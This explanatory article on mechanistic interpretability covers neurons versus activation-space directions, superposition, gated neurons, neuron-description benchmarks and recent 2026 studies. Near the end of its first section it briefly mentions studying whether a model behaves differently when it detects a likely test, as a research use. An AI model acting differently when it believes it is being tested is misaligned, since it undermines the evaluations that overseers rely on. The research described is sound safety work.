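# What It Means to Understand a Neural Network: Neurons, Directions and Causal Tests

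## Neurons, directions and the question of what counts as understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs improve. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind with billions of weights, and they are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every weight and repeat every calculation. Interpretability research tries to turn this complete record into something a person can understand, and its mechanistic branch does so by studying the network's internal workings. The field has a growing number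 of striking results but, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), little consensus on a framework for organizing them.

### How a transformer layer works

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

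The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. It multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Many recent models, including the one studied in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), use a variant in which the neuron forms two weighted sums and one acts as a gate on the other. The activation is still a single number, and it can be negative.

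What the neuron does with that number is just as simple. It adds to the residual stream its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it. A neuron with the output vector (1, −2, 0) and an activation of 3 adds (3, −6, 0). For a layer of n neurons with activations a and output vectors w, and leaving aside constants and a rescaling step, the whole operation is

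new x = x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Typically n is about four times the number of entries in x.

The activations of all n neurons on one input form a list of n numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, called activation space. A direction in this space is a vector of length one, which may point along an axis or at any angle between axes. A point's projection onto a direction is how far the point lies along it, found by multiplying their coordinates entry by entry and adding the products. Directions and projections in the residual stream work the same way.

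### A two-neuron example

Take a layer with only two neurons and a model that keeps track of two things about a text: how French it is and how legal it is. In the simplest arrangement neuron 1 carries "French" and neuron 2 carries "legal". Now turn both concepts by 45 degrees, so that "French" lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "legal" along (−0.71, 0.71). The same three texts then give these activations:

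| Text | Concepts along the axes | Concepts turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| French 2, legal 0 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| French 0, legal 2 | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| French 3, legal 1 | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

In the right-hand column, neuron 2 has an activation of 1.41 for both a French recipe and an English contract. Someone who inspected it alone would find that it responds to two unrelated things, and neuron 1 doesn't separate them either. But no information is lost, because the French and legal directions still separate the two features. The projection of (1.41, 2.83) on the French direction is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is 3, and its projection on the legal direction is −0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is 1.

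The architecture does not favour any set of axes for the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no more reason to expect a meaning in entry 17 than in any slanted direction. Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose the numbers in the table were the inputs to two neurons that replace negative values with zero. The point (0, 2) would pass through unchanged. The point for the English contract, (−1.41, 1.41), would become (0, 1.41), which projects 1 on "French" and 1 on "legal", so the contract would look equally French and legal. The neuron axes therefore affect the computation, but whether training places concepts along them is a separate, empirical question. That question is harder if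 a layer must represent three concepts with two neurons, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. The hypothesis that networks represent concepts with overlapping directions in this way is called superposition.

### The missing level of description

The 2023 article *decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that researchers know exactly what mathematical operations a trained network performs, but don't know why those operations produce the behaviour they see.

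The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, go further and hold that an explanation already exists. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. Its classification of an image can be deduced from the network's weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable class is chosen. On a standard philosophical account, that deduction explains the output, and it would still do so if the network were larger, though it would be harder to understand. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means turning such an explanation into a more understandable one. Many philosophers would not call something nobody can follow an explanation, but both sides agree that understanding is lacking.

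David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, provided terms for describing what is missing from our understanding of a system. In a 1982 book, he argued that one can study any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For a cash register, the problem is addition. The algorithm might be to add the digits from right to left, carrying as needed, and the parts might be metal wheels or electronic circuits.

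*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The goal, predicting the next token, is the level people know best because they specified it. From this goal, one would expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter, and GPT-4 did behave that way. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures do not describe current ones. Even for GPT-4, they help predict errors but do not show how the model counted. At the bottom level, implementation, the weights are available to anyone with a copy of the model. The algorithm, the level in between, is unknown because no programmer specified it and training left it spread over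 the weights. Ku and colleagues classify the study of neurons and circuits as implementation, though most people who do that work hope to use it to discover the algorithm.

### A microprocessor as test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether good data and standard tools are enough to understand a system, using one where they could check the answer. They treated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as a neuroscientist treats a brain. Using a simulation accurate to the single transistor, they recorded all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

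Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units that carry it out, such as an arithmetic unit that adds the contents of two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The methods had to recover this layered account.

The experiment closest to later work on neural networks was a lesion study. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and the remaining 186 each stopped exactly one. Those 186 transistors carry out small general-purpose functions, such as a step in an addition, so Jonas and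 Kording call the apparent finding that some are specific to a game such as Donkey Kong "grossly misleading".

Recording the chip's activity was no more informative than disabling its transistors. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although the ones plotted were known to have no direct part in setting it. A statistical method that reduced the activity to six components recovered real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that marks whether it is reading from memory or writing to it, but knowing that these signals exist does little to explain how the chip processes an instruction. An analysis of which regions influence which others got some links right (the registers do affect the accumulator, where results collect) but missed others that engineers know well.

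More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who already had all of it. They explain that starting a game uses many functions at once, so a game's failure to start doesn't show which function was lost, and that their methods didn't account for modules between the transistor and the game. They write that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Neural network researchers can choose inputs that isolate one computation, as Jonas and Kording recommend, and can test specific hypotheses about it. But the chip was easier in one respect, because engineers built it out of named modules, and there is no guarantee that training builds a network that way.

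Jonas and Kording could check their results against a textbook, but no textbook explains how a trained network works, so researchers have to argue about what would count as understanding one. Jonas and Kording mention one criterion, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who held that to understand a system is to be able to fix it when it breaks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose another, arguing that understanding needs a compact description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short set of rules leaves out much that a strong player needs. Networks that recognise everyday objects seem more like Go. At the time of the paper, attempts to compress them had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense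 of even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is because most of what such a network contains comes from the world, which is full of particulars that no clever rule will generate. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones.

The recipe for a neural network, meaning its architecture, training objective and learning rule, fits into a few pages of code. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, this recipe is what we can understand. They would say we understood the network itself if someone found an intermediate language in which to write down a capable network directly, without training it.

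Their remark that nobody had a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2 dates from 2019. Two years later Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers of one and two layers, without MLPs, and in 2026 Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of single neurons in a modern language model that predict when those neurons fire. The compactness argument still partly holds, because a catalogue with an accurate entry for every neuron could be far too long for anyone to grasp. But the argument concerns the network as a whole, and most research since 2019 has pursued the possibility that a network that is incompressible as a whole still does particular things in ways that can be described on a page.

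### Presence, use and mechanism

Much of the disagreement about such research comes from confusing three claims: that a piece of information is present in the model, that the model uses it, and that the model computes its answer in a certain way. The two-neuron layer shows that the first can be true without the second. The projection on the "legal" direction is 1 for the French legal text, so the information is present, and anyone who knows the direction can read it off. If the next layer contains a single neuron with input weights (0.71, 0.71), that neuron receives 3 from this text. It still receives 3 when the legal part is removed and the activations become (2.12, 2.12), so the model doesn't use the legal information.

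To show that a network uses information, one has to change something and see the output change. If the French part is removed instead, the next neuron receives 0, so the French information matters to this neuron. This test does not show how the model got that information, whether from accents, common short words or the name of a court, or what later layers do with the result. An account of the mechanism has to include those steps. On the chip, the clock signal found in the recordings showed only that information was present, and the lesions were a crude test of use. None of the methods revealed the mechanism, with its registers and adders.

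Researchers hold five views of what would count as understanding a network. The first is that neurons are the natural parts, and that people understand a network once they can say what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), holds that a network's own mechanisms are already "its legible building blocks". The second view takes directions in activation space as the units, because single neurons seemed to fire on too many unrelated inputs, as Shone and Dunlap recount in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). The third is that no claim about a unit should be accepted until someone has intervened on the model, by ablation or activation patching, and seen the predicted effect. The fourth is that separate successes in such tests are too easy to achieve, and that an explanation must be judged as a whole,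 by how well it reproduces what the full model does. The fifth, which Neel Nanda defends in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps with a task that matters, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a likely test.

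## The view that explaining neurons is enough

The argument for neurons as the natural parts of a network begins with the fact that the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Apart from some constants, an MLP layer adds nothing to the residual stream except the neurons' fixed vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. So someone who knew when every neuron fires, and what each neuron's vector does to the layers after it, would have a complete account of the MLPs. (Attention layers have no neurons in this sense and need an account of their own.)

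The units that researchers construct usually lack this completeness. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, but the sum only approximates the original. Tigges and colleagues prefer neurons because they let researchers study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy".

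A complete account of a network is of little use by itself, since the weights are also a complete account and nobody can follow them. Explaining neurons is useful only if a person can say briefly when a neuron fires and what its vector does. For several years most researchers thought this wasn't possible, because many neurons seemed to fire on unrelated things. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and two others at Anthropic argued that this impression was largely wrong.

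### Gated neurons and their two poles

Part of the argument turns on the gated neurons of current language models. In the common design, called SwiGLU, the two weighted sums are g · x and u · x, where x is the incoming vector and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The activation is

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into something close to zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and the second sum sets the sign and much of the size of what gets through:

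| Gate sum g · x | Second sum u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

In the first row the neuron adds 7.86 times its output vector to the residual stream, and in the second row it subtracts the same amount. The texts that produce these opposite effects may have nothing in common, so researchers who study such neurons describe the positive and negative firings separately and call each a pole of the neuron. Someone who pools the two will see a neuron with two unrelated functions, when each pole has only one. Separating the poles also makes neurons look simpler in the statistics, because a neuron that does two unrelated things, one with each sign, counts as two poles that each do one thing.

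### Vision circuits and the first scores for descriptions

The study of single neurons had its early successes in InceptionV1, a 2014 vision network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied this network, proposed that people could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. *Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers that detect curves. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and less as a curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover every orientation. Brightness, texture and colour don't affect their responses. InceptionV1 developed these detectors although it was trained only to classify images.

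The neurons in its deeper layers were harder to interpret. One fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any in the last layer made sense. Most of the field came to accept superposition as the explanation, with the added idea that a network short of neurons combines unrelated things because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere. If that is right, we learn almost nothing from which particular things share a neuron, since many other combinations would have worked as well.

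The first large attempt to describe neurons in a language model was *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short description of what they had in common. A second copy of GPT-4 then saw only the description and some new text, and guessed the neuron's activation on every token. Descriptions scored higher when these guesses were closer to the real activations. By the most generous measure the project used, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic asked a person to rate neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Both results concern models that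 were weak even then, and are weak evidence about current ones.

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. Detection, a method that needs less computation, tests only whether a reader can use a description to tell passages where the neuron fires from those where it is silent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical example, using a network designed to keep most neurons silent on any given token. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the small language model GPT-4o-mini described the passages with the highest activations. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten with the neuron active and ten without. It sorted 86.6% of them correctly, a 43% improvement over an ordinary network of equal predictive skill, which implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary network. Guessing would give 50%.

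A description can be far too broad and still get a high detection score. If a neuron fires only on French contracts, the description "French text" will separate its passages from random English ones almost perfectly. The same description would fail in simulation if the sample contained French recipes, because it predicts activity where the neuron has none. The *Sparse Transformer* test was also more likely to select strong activations than weak ones, which makes a high score easier to get because strong activations are usually easier to describe.

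### Cammarata's second look at the old evidence

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project. In his October 2026 essay, he takes back much of what both seemed to show. He presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Some of the essay's claims rest on Cammarata's judgement of what makes sense, but others come from experiments that could have contradicted him.

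Cammarata begins with the neuron for cats and cars. In the years around *Zoom In*, researchers investigated neurons largely by feature visualization, in which a program changes an image's pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation and the researcher looks at the result. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that this went wrong because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the program could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team forced the program to stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. They concluded that it detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the noses of cars and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and the fireboat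 are the best evidence for this reading, because nobody would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them.

The second case matters more for the theory, because *Zoom In* used it to introduce superposition. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata had found a circuit in which a signal for "car" seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This interpretation requires later neurons to read the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none do. He says his team used AI agents to trace the signals and cut connections one at a time, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. The car signal picks up this information on its way, and it then passes into the circuits that classify cars and those that classify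 dogs. Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit with the form that superposition would require.

Neurons still fire on things that look unrelated, which Cammarata explains by a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron looks polysemantic to someone who sees only the first and last of these, although each step led to something closely related. If most neurons develop this way, researchers can learn something from which things share a neuron, and they don't need to separate those things before studying the network.

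An obvious worry is that enough small steps can connect any two things. In one example, a neuron starts with rapeseed flowers and ends at broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Such a story is easy to make up afterwards. Cammarata replies that he has watched neurons develop during training and seen the steps happen. That is better evidence than a story, but he chose the neurons and judged for himself which steps were reasonable.

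His experiments with retrained networks are harder to dismiss, because the two theories predict different results. Superposition predicts that a network with fewer neurons will mix more unrelated things in each one. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones used broader categories instead. A large version had neurons for many specific cars, while a small one had a single neuron for many kinds of car. 高 describes a more drastic test, in which he cut the layer with the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. That layer has no residual stream around it, so the signal could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One, for curves and rings, did the work of the ten old curve detectors, and two others divided round shapes between them.

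Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the original InceptionV1 to its architecture, which trained badly in the deep layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. When he keeps the size and training data the same but makes the kind of architectural changes that later networks adopted to train better, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. This is a strong result, but it covers only one family of vision models. Features in images vary gradually in shape, colour and pose, so a network that runs short of space can always use broader categories. It is less clear what broader category would cover two unrelated facts about history, and only language models can provide evidence on that question.

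From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The 90% and 1.7% figures should not be compared, because they measure different things. Bills and colleagues counted neurons whose activations a model could predict from a description. Cammarata counts poles for which an auditor can name a main job, and he warns that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. One of his neurons is for Donald Trump but also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another is for the Titanic but also fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines.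 Whether these neurons have one job or several is a matter of taste. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs until Cammarata saw that it often fired where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it only looked at the text before. For these reasons he wants people to treat the 90% as a rough guide, and he thinks that why things share a neuron matters far more than how many neurons are clean.

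### A test on a modern language model

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, published the technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Tigges and colleagues looked for other problems that could still make neurons hopeless as units.

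Whether a short description can cover a neuron depends partly on how much its many weak activations matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test that kept only the strongest activations in each layer on each token, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that handle the token, and set the others to zero. Removing that 92.2% raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most of a neuron's influence on later layers comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A description that fits those activations and ignores the rest would then cover most of what the neuron does.

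The 7.8% figure leaves out the neurons of one shared expert, which processes every token and stayed fully on. When inneratom-ai included them, the rule kept about 18% of all active neurons. Average loss can also rise only slightly while loss on some rare kind of text rises a lot. And because different neurons are strong on different tokens, one still has to know about just as many neurons, though less about each.

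Tigges and colleagues test whether strong firings, too, are a jumble. For each firing, they trace the circuit of upstream neurons that drove it and downstream neurons that used it. They then group firings with similar circuits and call each group a mode. Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the same parts of the model cause the neuron to fire and the same parts use the result. They compare circuits rather than texts because judging whether texts are alike depends on what one counts as a single concept. Grouped this way, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest have a small number. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

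A clustering method will return a few clusters for almost any data, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions in activation space as baselines. A random direction mixes a great many neurons, and nobody thinks the model computes with it as a unit. If its firings fell into equally few groups, a small number of modes would not be evidence that neurons are units of computation. Tigges and colleagues conclude from the whole analysis that neurons are atomic units of computation, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their conclusion is about roles in the computation, and a neuron with a single mode may still fire on texts that no reader would group together.

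The remaining danger was that descriptions would sound right and predict nothing. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each, and Tigges and colleagues then tried the descriptions out in three ways:

| Test | What the description has to make possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling whether the neuron fires in a passage, against random text | 95% accuracy |
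| Simulation | Predicting the activation token by token, where activations are high | 73% of the restorable damage restored |
| Writing inputs | Composing new text that fires the neuron | Stronger firing than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is far above the 61% implied for the ordinary network in *Sparse Transformer*. Some of the difference may come from the models and some from the describers, since agents that can run experiments have an advantage over a small model that reads a list of passages. Random text is also an easy contrast, as the French contracts illustrate.

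The simulation test goes further than the one Bills and colleagues used because it measures how the simulated values affect the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues first ablate the neuron, which makes the predictions worse. They then have a judge model estimate the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and substitute these estimates for the real values. The estimates recover 73% of the loss that could be recovered this way. A description would do worse if it were vague about how strongly the neuron fires or wrong about where it fires. This is the best evidence so far that short descriptions of neurons capture something the model relies on. However, it covers only strong activations and one neuron at a time. Errors that are harmless for a single neuron might add up if a whole layer were replaced with its descriptions.

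Having an agent write new inputs that activate a neuron tests whether its description of the neuron holds beyond the examples it came from. If the agent had only listed what the known passages share, there would be no reason to expect its inputs to activate the neuron more strongly than every passage in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Success shows that the description identifies what activates the neuron most strongly, though other things may activate it too.

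### From what fires a neuron to what it adds

All the scores for descriptions so far concern when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap, the two researchers at Anthropic, argue that much of the apparent confusion disappears when you look instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 interpreted neurons as detecting patterns in text and making particular words more likely.

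Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what an output vector does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a way to find the concepts a model is about to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one fixed table per layer, which turns a vector into a list of words. Researchers can use it to look up which words a neuron's vector promotes. The readings are imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute so much noise that they spoil the average, and they have built a version that mostly discards those positions.

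Shone and Dunlap take up three reasons people have given for abandoning neurons. The best known is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found a neuron that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the Gospels. The tool is John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Shone and Dunlap also looked for cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, and found them in about 1% of their sample or less.

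That figure measures something narrower than what the objection was about. A neuron can fire in any number of unrelated situations and still count, as long as what it adds makes sense as one thing. This may be enough for someone who wants to know what the model does next, but finding out what the model has recognised in the text also requires an account of the inputs. Whether a neuron's contribution makes sense as one thing also depends heavily on the choice of concept. In the case of the John neuron, "John" is one word but refers to two people, whom some other part of the model has to distinguish. The J-lens describes contributions in words, so it may also miss a contribution that no word fits.

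Another reason for giving up on neurons was that models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, so researchers would have to learn a new code for every layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it easier to trace a circuit through the model, because a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer that promote the same word are likely to be doing the same thing.

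The last objection was that facts are spread over many neurons, so no single neuron holds any of them. Shone and Dunlap confirm that facts are spread out. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

Readable in this sense means that every contribution has a sensible label. Explaining how the model recalls the fact also requires describing how the contributions combine, and there may be a great many of them. For example, inneratom-ai estimates that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. For work on this scale, Cammarata proposes having AI agents follow the data through neurons and circuits and run the experiments that test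 each explanation.

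## The view that directions in activation space are the right units

If a model uses hundreds of neurons to recall one fact, it may be easier to describe the pattern they form together than each neuron separately. Such a pattern is a direction in activation space. Each neuron's axis is also a direction, so people who hold this view accept that some neurons are readable. But they deny there is any general reason to expect meaning along the axes rather than at an angle to them.

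### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on directions starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular. On this hypothesis every feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ. When the feature is present with strength fᵢ, it contributes fᵢ times dᵢ to the layer's activations x, and the contributions of different features add:

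x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Projecting the activation vector x onto a feature's direction measures the feature's strength. The measurement is exact if the feature directions are at right angles and approximate if they overlap. The hypothesis concerns only how the layer stores a feature, so the feature itself can depend on the input in complicated ways. For example, nobody can write down how sarcasm depends on a text's words, but the layer could still use one direction to store whether a text is sarcastic.

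Elhage and colleagues argue that storing features as directions benefits a network because a neuron can pick out such a feature with a single weighted sum. A feature stored in some other way would take more layers to extract.

The early evidence came from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". But this arithmetic worked less generally than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

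Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version but can't refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, since these details matter. In two language models, for example, a simple linear rule mapped countries to their capitals, but no such rule mapped companies to their chief executives, apparently because the training data mentioned those pairs together less often. Even where a direction exists, it can drift from layer to layer and its strength can level off, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls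 the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, which seems about right.

### Room for more features than neurons

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

Suppose a layer with 4,096 neurons stores 40,000 features in random directions. The projection of one direction on another is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. When 100 features are active with strength 1, their projections on any other feature's direction partly cancel and typically add up to an error of about 0.16. This error, called interference, is tolerable. If all 40,000 features were active, it would be about 3.1, larger than the strength of any active feature. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, with few active at once.

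Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would discover this trick. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the vector for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared error, with errors on more important features counting more.

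In the smallest example, five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When that rose to 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 projects 0.31 on each neighbour. It projects −0.81 on each of the other two. The readings are then as follows, before the network applies b and ReLU:

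| Direction | Only feature 1 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the two negative readings. The network can also remove the two false readings of 0.31 by lengthening every vector from 1 to about 1.2 and subtracting 0.45 from each reading. The longer vectors multiply all readings by 1.45, because the network uses the vectors both to store features and to read them. After the subtraction and ReLU, the reading is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. However, any feature with a strength below 0.31 is also read as 0. The trained networks made a correction of this kind.

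When features 1 and 3 are both active, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. After the same correction, the network outputs only feature 2. How much this error matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 10% of the time, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs, and if each is active 1% of the time, on about 0.1%. So when features become ten times rarer, these overlaps become about eighty times rarer, and beyond some point the network does better by storing every feature.

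These networks prove that training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence that it did so in language models, because Elhage and colleagues designed the data to have many independent, sparse features and gave the network few dimensions. They argue that real language models use superposition because these models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and probably about more such people than they have neurons. But Cammarata found that small vision networks used broader categories instead. Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Tigges and colleagues found their readable neurons in a model of this type, so their result may not apply to other types.

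A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the next token with certainty in that situation and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though there is no superposition. Looking for directions wouldn't help here, because the layer doesn't distinguish the two situations.

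### A unit whose meaning changed with the dataset

Some units seem to represent a single concept only because researchers have looked at too narrow a range of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten from each collection that activated a unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat or a briefcase. The units they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

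They attribute this to the geometry of activation space. Each collection of sentences fills its own region, and sentences that are close together resemble one another. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together, so they have something in common whether or not the direction means anything.

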